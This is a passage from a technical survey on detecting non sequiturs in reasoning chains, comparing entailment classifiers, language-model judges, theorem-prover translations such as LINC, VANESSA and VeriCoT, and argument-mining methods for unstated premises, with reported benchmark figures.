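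Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, divided correctness into two parts. Within a step, they separate the premise clauses from the conclusion clause and take the entailment probability, so a neutral conclusion scores low. Across steps, they check that the conclusion doesn't contradict the context or any earlier conclusion. The chain's score on each measure is that of its worst step. They also offer a looser measure for steps that omit a premise:

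PVI(premises → conclusion) = log g(conclusion | premises) − log g′(conclusion)

The models g and g′ estimate the probability of the conclusion's wording with and without the premises, so the measure is high when the premises make the conclusion easier to predict. A premise can do this without supporting the conclusion, just by being about the same subject.

To test the two parts, Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into EntailmentBank chains and used Somers' D to measure how well a metric separated flawed chains from good ones. D is the share of flawed-good pairs the metric ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect metric scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0.

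| Check | Invented content | Negated statement | Swap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment within the step | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| No contradiction across steps | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Entailment within the step, using the dataset's own premises and conclusions | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

Of these errors, invented content is the closest to a non sequitur, and the contradiction check barely detects it. The last row shows that the entailment check was weak partly because the steps were badly divided.

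Agreement with human judgement was much lower on chains with natural errors. On errors that annotators labelled as faulty logical deduction, ReCEval's correctness scores reached a D of 0.25 for grade-school mathematics and 0.16 for DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs. ROSCOE's NLI metrics scored 0.22 and 0.01 on the same data. If there are no ties, a D of 0.25 means ranking 62.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The ROSCOE paper reports higher figures for its NLI metrics, from 0.35 to 0.58 on five human-labelled datasets, but each is the best result over several types of error, including some unrelated to logic.

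Choosing a threshold was also difficult. Golovneva and colleagues found that their scores separated good from altered chains within one dataset but drifted between datasets. For one of their similarity metrics, a threshold of about 0.95 worked on EntailmentBank but would have flagged nearly every chain in another dataset, including the unaltered ones.

### People and models on the same inferences

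Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, compared people and models on 100 examples from each of ten datasets. Three were NLI datasets, five came from questions about a passage, and two were written explanations. People and models judged whether a premise, usually several sentences long, supports a hypothesis. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as "not supported", as they would for a non sequitur detector. RoBERTa was the dedicated NLI classifier. Scores are macro-F1, and the last column shows how often two annotators gave the same answer.

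| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-4 | People | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| ANLI (difficult NLI) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cosmos QA (everyday situations) | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Entailer (science facts) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Average of all ten | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

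GPT-4 and the human annotators performed about equally well overall. The annotators were slightly better at simple deductions, which take one step and depend on substitution, negation or the meaning of a word, while GPT-4 was clearly better at combining several pieces of information. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this advantage to GPT-4's training on long texts and to the limits of human short-term memory, which holds about four items, but they tested neither explanation.

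People and GPT-4 did about equally well on inferences with missing information. Both could supply missing common knowledge, but they did worse when the missing fact was specific to the situation and nobody could know it without being told, such as something about a person in the story. They tended to invent these facts, which is how a non sequitur gets missed. A reader who assumes that the café keeps the museum's hours will find nothing wrong with line 4.

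GPT-4 is several generations old, so the model scores are weak evidence about current systems. RoBERTa's dependence on its training data is a more lasting problem. It beat GPT-4 on FEVER, a kind of data it had trained on, but fell far behind on questions about everyday and social situations.

### Why classifiers fail on reasoning steps

One cause is the length of the training examples. The standard large NLI datasets, such as MNLI, mostly have single-sentence premises, whereas a reasoning step may depend on several sentences from different parts of a chain. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used a classifier that scored 90.2% on MNLI to check answers against passages. It rejected 78.5% of answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of correct answers to answerable ones. If it wrongly rejected valid reasoning steps at the same 17.5%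 rate, it would flag three or four steps in a chain of 20 valid ones. The researchers got these results by rewriting the one relevant sentence to stand alone. Without that rewriting, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

Their analysis also includes an example of the classifier catching an unsupported answer. Asked who plays the bad guy in the series *The Good Place*, a question-answering system answered Ted Danson, which is correct and would have passed a check on the final answer. The classifier rejected it because the passage stated only that Danson plays Michael, not that Michael is the bad guy.

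Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from patterns that annotators leave in the examples they write. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues named these patterns "annotation artifacts" in 2018. If annotators often write a contradiction by adding "not" to a sentence, a classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, without using the premise. The 2005 data already had an artifact, although the PASCAL organisers had tried to prevent word overlap from predicting the answer. They noticed afterwards that pairs with very high overlap were more often false than true. Several competing teams noticed too, and it affected the design or performance of their systems.

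In some training data, word overlap between premise and conclusion tends to accompany entailment, and a classifier that learns this pattern will miss non sequiturs that reuse words from their premises. For example, in "The museum next to the café is closed, so the café is closed", the conclusion appears word for word in the premise but doesn't follow from it. Reasoning chains constantly reuse wording, so relying on overlap would cause more errors there than in ordinary text.

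Some methods fail because they compare only two sentences at a time. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "Today is Monday" together entail that the museum is closed today, but neither does alone, so a pairwise check returns "neutral" twice for a valid step. You et al. found that the pairwise checks from ROSCOE and ReCEval could not detect errors that involve several premises together. On DeltaBench, the best of these checks scored 57.1%, about 13 points below the checker that used all the earlier claims at once.

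Better training can't remove disagreement among the people who write the labels. In the comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 51% of the time on Cosmos QA, about the rate expected from coin tosses. Tafjord and colleagues attribute noise in their training data to the imprecise definition of entailment. Detailed scoring rules, such as those of Weir and colleagues, reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. Benchmarks can also understate the difficulty of checking real reasoning, which includes the kind of vague examples that the 2005 annotators were told to avoid.

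Sanyal and colleagues trained an open model, Flan-T5, to judge which of two hypotheses a premise supports better, rather than to give a firm yes or no. The model scored 0.78 on the full ten-dataset benchmark, against 0.79 for GPT-4. They then used it to discard reasoning chains that did not support their own answers, and took a majority vote among the rest. This raised accuracy by about 6% on average, but by only about 1.7% for ChatGPT, whose chains had fewer such faults.

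### The move to general language models

Recent checkers mostly use a general language model to judge entailment. When Prasad and colleagues tried this in 2023, replacing their classifier with GPT-3.5 on 50 chains, agreement hardly changed, but by 2025 the practice was common. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the model a step's premises and conclusion and has it answer only "true" or "false" to whether the premises entail the conclusion. *SAFE* (2026) checks each step as a model answers a question from several passages. Its verifier returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and advice on how to correct the step, whereas an NLI classifier returns only probabilities.

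A general-purpose language model does not necessarily check steps better than an entailment classifier. You et al. found that the small Qwen3-4B often labelled the next claim as entailed whether or not it was, so it misses many non sequiturs.

Dedicated classifiers are still used where calling a large model for every comparison would be too expensive. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) uses one, a version of DeBERTa, to map very long chains. It links two parts of a chain when the classifier's score for entailment or contradiction exceeds 0.7. A second network takes the resulting graph and a numerical summary of each step's text as input and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its accuracy was 77% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with 88% on programming problems and 72% on competition mathematics.

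These figures are weak evidence for entailment as a check on steps, because the system never judges whether a particular step is valid. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the text summaries with facts about each step's position in the graph, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%. The entailment and contradiction links alone were therefore poor predictors of whether the answer was right, except on programming problems, where accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%.

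No published study seems to have directly tested dedicated classifiers against the frontier models of 2026 on step validity. The shift to general models is based instead on their wider knowledge, their ability to read many premises at once and the explanations they can give.

Researchers can also define "entail" in a prompt, whereas a classifier's definition is fixed in training. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) tells the model to act as a literal logician and answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". The prompt forbids using "Unknown" to express doubt about the model's own reasoning, so the label should mean only that the premises leave the question open. The true-or-false prompt in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* doesn't define "entail", so the model could apply either the strict or the everyday sense.

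## Translating steps into formal logic

A language model may not apply strict logic even when told to. Formal logic is more reliable because a program can test by fixed rules whether one formula follows from others. But the premises and conclusion must first be written as formulas. Current systems usually use a language model for this task, which researchers call autoformalisation.

### One step in symbols

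Most systems use first-order logic. It has names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, signs for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→), and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Line 3 of the museum chain, with its two premises, becomes:

p1: ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(museum, d))

p2: Monday(today)

c: Closed(museum, today)

A theorem prover typically tests this by refutation. It assumes the premises and the negation of the conclusion, ¬Closed(museum, today), and searches for a contradiction. Substituting "today" for d turns p1 into Monday(today) → Closed(museum, today). With p2, this gives Closed(museum, today), which contradicts the assumption. The premises therefore cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so the step is valid.

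Line 4 has the premise Closed(museum, today) and the conclusion Closed(café, today). Adding ¬Closed(café, today) to the premise produces no contradiction, because the museum can be closed while the café is open. The premise doesn't prove the opposite either, so the result is "undetermined", the counterpart of the neutral label in NLI, and the detector flags the step.

A proof can fail for reasons other than a non sequitur. The translation may have lost a detail or broken the syntax, the writer may have left an obvious premise unsaid, or the prover may have run out of time. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 formalise explanations from three datasets. The prover at first accepted 36% of explanations in the dataset where each was one sentence long, 12% in the one where they typically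 had two sentences, and 2% in the one where they had up to 16. After up to ten rounds of revision by GPT-4, the rates rose to 84%, 55% and 37%. Low initial rates often came from syntax errors, which can occur even when the logic is sound.

### Detection rates on labelled steps

To measure how often such flags are right, Sadeddine and Suchanek built a benchmark of 1,409 chains with 5,194 steps and labelled each step for validity and groundedness. The ranges in the table cover the different versions of each source.

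| Source | Chains | Steps | Valid steps | Grounded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (synthetic facts and rules) | 447 | 2,262 | 48–53% | 68–100% |
| ProntoQA (synthetic puzzles with invented words) | 150 | 438 | 41–70% | 59–96% |
| FOLIO (varied, realistic logic problems) | 612 | 1,714 | 51–67% | 73–88% |
| EntailmentBank (science explanations) | 200 | 780 | 47–52% | 81–83% |

The ProofWriter and EntailmentBank chains were originally correct, and the researchers planted errors in them by negating a sentence, swapping in an irrelevant one or, in ProofWriter only, deleting a premise. Three language models wrote the chains for the other two sources, so the errors there are natural.

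The researchers compared several kinds of checker. One used either a DeBERTa classifier or a prompted LLaMa3 8B for NLI. Another was LINC, a 2023 system that uses a language model, here the same LLaMa3, to translate each step into first-order logic for a prover.

They also built VANESSA, a hybrid that avoids full translation. Its hand-written grammar patterns split sentences at words such as "and", "if" and "every" but leave each clause whole, so "Alex plays football" remains a single unit. An NLI model then looks for links between clauses, for example that "Alex plays football" entails "Alex does sports". VANESSA adds each link as a rule, and a logical reasoner searches for a proof. VANESSA's fully symbolic mode has no NLI model, so two clauses match only if their wording is identical.

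Sadeddine and Suchanek's scores treat "valid" as the positive class, so they need converting. Take the 653 FOLIO steps that LLaMa2 wrote. About 51% are valid, which makes 333 valid steps and 320 invalid ones. Prompted NLI has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.95 for "valid":

- Valid steps passed: 0.95 × 333 = 316, which leaves 17 false alarms.
- All steps passed: 316 / 0.60 = 527.
- Invalid steps passed: 527 − 316 = 211, so it misses 66% of the 320 invalid steps and catches 34%.

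For the fully symbolic VANESSA, with 0.97 and 0.24, the same arithmetic gives 82 passed steps, 80 of them valid. VANESSA misses only 2 invalid steps but flags 253 valid ones.

| Checker | Precision and recall for "valid" | Invalid steps caught | Valid steps flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted NLI (LLaMa3) | 0.60, 0.95 | 34% | 5% | 87% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.72, 0.69 | 72% | 31% | 69% |
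| VANESSA with LLaMa3 | 0.74, 0.69 | 75% | 31% | 70% |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 0.81, 0.60 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| LINC | 0.85, 0.48 | 91% | 52% | 63% |
| VANESSA, fully symbolic | 0.97, 0.24 | 99% | 76% | 56% |

Each method that catches more invalid steps also flags at least as many valid ones. Since 49% of these steps are invalid, a program that flagged every step would be right 49% of the time, and the fully symbolic checker is right only 56% of the time. However, 97% of the steps it passes are valid. The checker is therefore useful for certifying the minority of steps it can prove, though it detects non sequiturs poorly.

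Some of the misses are debatable. One step concludes that Rock is neither a monkey nor a bird because "an animal is either a monkey or a bird" and Rock is not an animal. It is strictly invalid because no premise states that monkeys and birds are animals, but a fair reader would supply that premise and accept the step.

The prover helped most when the planted error was a deleted premise. By the same conversion, prompted NLI missed about 24% of the invalid ProofWriter steps with a deleted premise, but only about 5% of those with a planted negation. LINC missed at most 2% of either kind. A step with a deleted premise has too little support but contains nothing false or off-topic, so the error is easy to overlook when reading. A prover, however, cannot complete the proof without the missing premise. ProofWriter's uniform sentences are unusually easy to translate, so LINC's advantage may not extend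 to ordinary prose.

### Why good steps fail

LINC has far more trouble with varied wording. On EntailmentBank, 45% to 46% of its attempts ended in an execution error, which Sadeddine and Suchanek always counted as a verdict of "unsound". On FOLIO, 25% of the 653 steps ended in an error, so about 163 of LINC's 465 "unsound" verdicts, roughly a third, came from failed runs and carry no information about the reasoning. The fully symbolic VANESSA never crashed on EntailmentBank, but it approved only 4% of the valid steps because it cannot match "is selected in the Top List" with "is in the Top List".

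A formula can run in a prover and still mistranslate the original sentence. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 10,830 chains that ten models wrote for problems from ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. In their system, MATP, GPT-4o translates the problem and the chain in one pass, and a prover labels each step true, false or unknown. In one FOLIO chain, GPT-4o translated "a pet dog is a type of pet" as "every dog is a pet", and the prover could not confirm a step that is trivially true. In another problem, GPT-4o used two different predicates for "referee observer", which broke the link between two premises.

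On a hand-labelled sample of 600 chains, MATP's macro-F1 for the step labels averaged 94% on ProntoQA, 91% on ProofWriter and 84% on FOLIO. GPT-4o scored between 45% and 49% when prompted to judge the steps itself. However, the comparison favours MATP because the system used an answer key, which would not be available for a new question. Whenever the prover's result for the final conclusion disagreed with the key, MATP translated the problem again, for up to three attempts in all. Even with that help, it failed to analyse 32% of the FOLIO chains, compared with about 1% for each of the synthetic sources.

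MATP's prover checks whether each conclusion follows from the problem's original premises, rather than from the premises that the step relies on. If a writer draws a conclusion from an irrelevant fact, MATP still labels the step true when the conclusion follows from other facts in the problem. A high score for MATP is therefore only partial evidence that it detects non sequiturs.

### VeriCoT

A perfect translation would still leave valid-seeming steps unproved, because writers omit premises. In the legal problems of *Know Your Limits* (2026), the solver often returned "neutral" where language models had answered "entailment", since the formulas lacked the assumptions that connect the premises to the conclusion. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, deal with this by having a language model propose the missing premises. Their system, VeriCoT, handles each step as follows:

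1. The model translates the step into a formula, reusing the predicates of earlier steps and declaring new ones where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the step is "untranslatable".
2. A solver called Z3 checks whether the formulas established so far contradict the new one. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. If the established formulas entail the new one, the step passes and joins them.
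4. Otherwise, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The program translates these and discards any that conflict with what it has established. If the remaining premises complete the proof, the step passes. If not, it is "ungrounded".

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain about whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step, taken from the question, is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The second is that he is at most 18 years old in 2023:

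F2: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The established formulas include birthYear(charlie) = 2005, but nothing connects birth years with ages. The model therefore supplies a common-sense premise:

P2: ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, F2 now follows. The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The source document supports this step because its rule covers every child under 21 living with a parent. The last step, that Charlie qualifies, follows from the earlier steps without a new premise.

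People can easily misjudge formulas, even in an example this short. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But P2 only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would find no contradiction in these formulas, so VeriCoT should report the step as ungrounded.

The VeriCoT paper tests its method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, tax-law problems from LegalBench and biomedical questions from BioASQ. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's results.

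| Test | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| LegalBench (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Feng and colleagues' claim that a pass strongly predicts a right answer holds for ProofWriter, but in law and biomedicine the gaps are only 8 and 4 percentage points. About 56 and 86 chains passed in those two tests, so chance could explain both gaps. Their "precision" also refers to final answers, since nobody labelled the individual steps. The results therefore don't show how many non sequiturs VeriCoT catches or how many of its flags are false alarms.

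Premise generation accounts for most of the passes. Without it, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains, 2.9% of the BioASQ chains and 0.6% of the tax-law chains passed. Almost any step becomes provable if the right premise is added, so a second model call can judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

Some flags identify real faults. One BioASQ chain included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, followed by the conclusion that these channels also let through large therapeutic molecules. The model supplied the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction. Other flags are less useful. A tax-law chain failed because one step contained the phrase "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's formal language cannot express "might".

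When Feng and colleagues had the model revise the chains that failed, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of right answers rose or fell by less than 2 points. The tax-law chain passed once the model deleted the step containing the hedge. Pass rates can therefore rise because chains have become easier to translate, even if the reasoning has not improved.

### LogicTrack

VeriCoT checks a finished chain. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, instead check each step as the model writes it, so that later steps need not build on a bad one. The model must state each step's premises, any background knowledge and the conclusion separately. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts, Z3 tests them by refutation, and the step gets a score:

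score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem or from acceptable common sense and don't contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 for a proved step and 0 for a step that Z3 refutes or that the model cannot formalise. An undecided step gets partial credit, because the solver may be unable to settle it. The score combines the two, weighted by λ. If the score is below 0.8, or the chain's average falls below 0.5, the model rewrites the step using feedback on what went wrong. When the retries run out, the best version stays in the chain.

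One step that Hu and colleagues label a non sequitur comes from a puzzle with invented words. The step concludes that Alex is not a wumpus "since zumpuses are dull and cannot be cold", although being dull has nothing to do with being cold.

The LogicTrack experiments covered seven models and eight sets of problems. In ordinary chains, the average share of steps that the solver failed to verify ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the model. With LogicTrack, the range was 19% to 55%. For GPT-4o-mini, the unverified share fell from 37% to 19% while accuracy rose from 71% to 78%.

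An unverified step is not necessarily a bad one, though. Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had both the highest accuracy in ordinary chains and the largest share of unverified steps. On ProntoQA it answered 99% of the questions correctly, yet 64% of its steps went unverified. It could hardly have solved so many multi-step puzzles if most of its inferences were wrong, so the translator probably handles its writing style poorly.

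### How bad steps get proofs

Provers can also approve steps that readers would reject, partly because "if" means something different in formal logic than in ordinary language. In standard logic, "if A then B" means only "not A, or B", a reading called material implication. The sentence is therefore true whenever B is true, whatever A is. For example, a prover can derive "If all pigs can fly, then the Earth revolves around the Sun" from the fact that the Earth revolves around the Sun.

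The other difference is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a chain contains both "the museum is closed today" and "the museum is open today". A prover working by refutation adds the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. The premises already contain one, so the proof succeeds for any conclusion, including one about the café. A mistranslated premise that conflicts with another can have the same effect, which is why VeriCoT and LogicTrack both check their premises for consistency.

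Sadeddine and Suchanek changed the rules of VANESSA's reasoner to prevent such proofs. The reasoner can derive "if A then B" only when B does not already follow without A, and it similarly restricts what can be derived from a contradiction. With this reasoner, the LLaMa3 version of VANESSA catches 75% of the invalid steps among the 653 and flags 31% of the valid ones. With a conventional solver, it catches 52% of the invalid steps and flags 41% of the valid ones.

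VANESSA's remaining mistakes come mainly from its NLI model. It approved this syllogism:

- All professional tennis players are athletes.
- Djokovic is an athlete.
- So Djokovic is a professional tennis player.

The argument has the same invalid form as the earlier one about popes and the Vatican. In symbols, the premises are ∀x (Tennis(x) → Athlete(x)) and Athlete(djokovic), and Tennis(djokovic) does not follow from them. But the NLI model judged that "Djokovic is an athlete" entails "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", and VANESSA added this as a rule, which made the proof trivial. Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that the model had learned in training that Djokovic is a tennis player, which would make this a machine version of belief bias.

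A mistranslation can also lead LINC to approve an invalid step. Sadeddine and Suchanek examined the 31 invalid steps that LINC had approved in LLaMa3's FOLIO chains and traced every approval to the translation. The prover had correctly proved something that the step did not state.

A translator may even repair the error that the detector is meant to find. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction", where an invalid step becomes a true formal statement. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts examined a system that formalises students' mathematical proofs and judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system fixed it despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

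Checking that invalid steps become false statements would miss some bad translations. *FaithformBench* gives the example of a translator that turns every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". Its output would always have the right truth value but contain nothing of the original argument.

### Does translation only move the problem?

These failures support an objection to the whole approach. In *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, Sadeddine and Suchanek argue that anyone who distrusts a language model's reasoning has no reason to trust its translation into logic. Their system, VANESSA, reduces the need for trust by using a model only to judge whether one short clause entails another, which a person can usually check easily.

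The Djokovic case supports this reply. VANESSA was wrong, but its proof contains the line "Djokovic is an athlete" entails "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", which a reader can reject without training in logic. LINC's formulas are harder to inspect because the reader has to compare each one with the original sentence and notice what is missing. Having another model inspect the formulas only partly solves this. According to *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), models acting as judges catch obvious fabrications in a translation but miss subtle manipulation.

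The objection also goes too far in assuming that a model translates no better than it reasons. Sadeddine and Suchanek used the same LLaMa3 to judge steps directly (prompted NLI) and to translate them for a prover (LINC). On the 653 FOLIO steps, prompted NLI caught 34% of the invalid steps and LINC caught 91%, but the false alarm rate was 5% for prompted NLI and 52% for LINC. Both of LINC's rates include some flags that came only from failed runs. Translation therefore changes the result, mostly by trading missed errors for false alarms.

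This can be worthwhile for someone examining a single disputed step, because a proof or a failed proof shows exactly which premise to argue about. It helps much less when nobody reads the proofs. With LLaMa3 as its NLI model, VANESSA approved about 311 of the 653 steps, and about 81 of those were invalid. Finding them would require reading the proofs of the approved steps as well as the flagged ones.

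## Unstated premises and sufficient support: methods from argument mining

A failed proof often means only that the writer left out a premise, which is very common outside mathematics. Argument mining, which deals with such text, is the task of finding the premises and conclusions in ordinary prose, such as essays, debates and social media posts, and working out which statements support or attack others.

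The result is a graph with statements as nodes and links between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) builds this graph by prompting a language model in stages. The model lists the statements in the argument, identifies the main conclusion, and finds its premises, then the premises for those premises, and so on. Later stages write out unstated premises. They also distinguish linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, which each support it independently. Lines 1 and 2 of the museum chain are linked, while the café's dark windows and locked door would be convergent.

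On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time, and annotators rated its handling of unstated premises 2.86 out of 3 on average. It did far worse on student essays, where its F1 score for links was 0.4 out of 100, largely because a statement counted as found only if its boundaries matched the annotators' exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct statements, the score rose to 22.9, well below the 55.7 of an earlier trained system that had to find the statements itself. On long texts, a detector that relied on such graphs would often test a conclusion against the wrong premises.

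Even a correct graph wouldn't show which steps are non sequiturs, because a support link means that the writer offers one statement as a reason for another, not that the reason is good. Line 3 of the museum chain is the writer's reason for line 4, so a correct graph links them whether or not line 4 follows.

### Any step becomes valid with the right premise

Suppose that p1, ..., pn do not entail c. One more premise, "if p1, ..., pn are true, then c is true", always fixes this:

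p1, ..., pn, (p1 ∧ ... ∧ pn → c) ⊢ c

Adding the premise "if the museum is closed today, the café is closed today" makes step 4 of the museum chain valid. But the premise gives nobody a reason to believe line 4, because it only repeats that the conclusion follows. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes this as a well-known objection to judging a reconstructed argument by validity alone. A detector therefore has to decide which added premises are acceptable, because it will never flag anything if it accepts them all and will flag most ordinary reasoning if it accepts none.

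Two more informative premises would also complete step 4:

- The café belongs to the museum and keeps its hours.
- Every café closes whenever the building next door does.

The second premise is absurd. The first is plausible, since many museums run a café, but a reader can't know that it's true of this café without being told. By contrast, the premise missing from step 5, that a closed café serves no lunch, is common knowledge. Step 4 therefore remains a non sequitur unless the context supports the first premise, for example by mentioning a sign that reads "Museum Café".

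Writers sometimes leave a premise out because it is weak. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let contestable claims pass when a slogan only implied them, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims outright. This is a reason for a detector to show any premise it had to add, even when it accepts the step.

### Warrants and charitable reconstruction

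In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the general rule behind a step its warrant. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and British nationality law backs it. Because a warrant is general, a checker can test it on other cases. If the warrant for step 4 is "a café next door to a closed museum is closed", every open café beside a closed museum counts against it. A checker can't test the conditional about this one café on this one day against other cases.

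Charitable reconstruction means completing an argument with the most reasonable premises that fit the text. A reader can err by supplying a silly premise, which creates a straw man, or a good premise that the writer never had in mind, which repairs the argument. Some translators into formal logic make a similar mistake when they silently correct errors they should preserve.

Pastor and Oostdijk narrow the choice of premises with argumentation schemes, a catalogue of common argument patterns drawn up by Douglas Walton and colleagues. In one scheme, the premises are that action A is wrong and that X did A, and the conclusion is that X deserves condemnation. In one tweet, the writer accuses someone of mandating a useless vaccine and says that person should go to jail. The tweet contains the second premise and the conclusion, so the annotator supplies the first premise, that such a mandate is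 wrong. Annotators must keep adding premises until the argument is deductively valid, which guarantees that nothing is missing, while the scheme stops them from inserting an arbitrary conditional.

This method recovers the premises the writer relied on but doesn't test whether they are good, and annotators reconstruct fallacious arguments in the same way. Annotators can also still disagree. For 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration, their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

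### How often careful explanations are incomplete

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) measured how much of the invalidity in human reasoning comes from missing premises. They used explanations that people had written or assembled as models of good reasoning for three datasets. WorldTree and QASC explain answers to science questions, and e-SNLI explains why one sentence entails another. Trained annotators translated samples into first-order logic and gave each explanation one verdict.

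| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 39% | 25% | 63% | 42% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 39% | 22% | 18% | 26% |
| Logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| No discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% | 20% |

A strict detector would flag 58% of these explanations, but nearly half of those need only a reasonable extra premise, which leaves about 32% as non sequiturs in the sense used here. The difference is largest for WorldTree, where the share drops from 61% to 22%. These numbers are rough, because the two annotators gave the same verdict on only 72% of the explanations they both labelled. Valentino and colleagues also describe samples of 100 per dataset, but their percentages fit counts out of 49 or 51.

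One WorldTree question illustrates charitable reading. It asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. Read literally, these facts leave open whether the environment also affects inherited characteristics, so the annotators read the last one as "affects only acquired characteristics", which is probably what the writer meant. The argument was still invalid, because no fact connected a change in the environment with the environment itself. The annotators judged this missing link to be a plausible general principle and put the explanation in the second row.

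The logical errors are harder to excuse. In one QASC explanation, the conclusion that chordates are vertebrates rests on the fact that both have a closed circulatory system, which is the same mistake as in the syllogism about Djokovic. In another, the conclusion that plants need animals to reproduce rests on the premises that plants need seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. The annotators found no discernible argument in the second explanation. Adding the premise that only animals disperse seeds would complete the argument, but that premise isn't acceptable because wind disperses seeds too.

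### Choosing the missing premise

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which Ivan Habernal and colleagues published in 2018, turns the problem into multiple choice. Each of its 1,970 items has a premise, a claim and two possible warrants, only one of which connects the premise to the claim. In one item, the premise is that the writer looks forward to reading the comments under articles, and the claim is that comment sections have not failed. The correct warrant is that comments are a welcome distraction from work, and the incorrect one is that they always distract the writer from work.

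The language model BERT soon reached 77% accuracy, about three points below the average untrained person. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao traced this success to cue words such as "not", which appeared more often in right warrants than in wrong ones. They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right and wrong warrants swapped, so that no word favoured either option. BERT's accuracy fell to about chance, which means it had learned almost nothing about whether a warrant connects a premise to a claim.

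Scores are now much higher. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested general language models on the task in *ArgBench*, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 when given four solved examples. The items come from the original dataset, so they still contain the cues. A model has little opportunity to learn those cues from four examples, though it may have learned them already if the dataset was in its training data. When Ajjour and colleagues prompted the same model to reason step by step, its score dropped to 0.55. Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.67, but this is weak evidence that reasoning hurts, because across the reasoning tasks as a whole Qwen ran out of space before answering 78% of the time, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random one.

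### Generating the missing premise

A detector usually has no list of candidate premises to choose from. VeriCoT has a language model propose them for chains of reasoning, and Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, do something similar for everyday arguments:

1. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 reads a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three statements that lead from one to the other.
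2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a program converts the graphs into formulas.
3. A second model compares the parts of the formulas and treats those with similar meanings as identical.
4. A solver tests whether the premise and the added statements together entail the claim.

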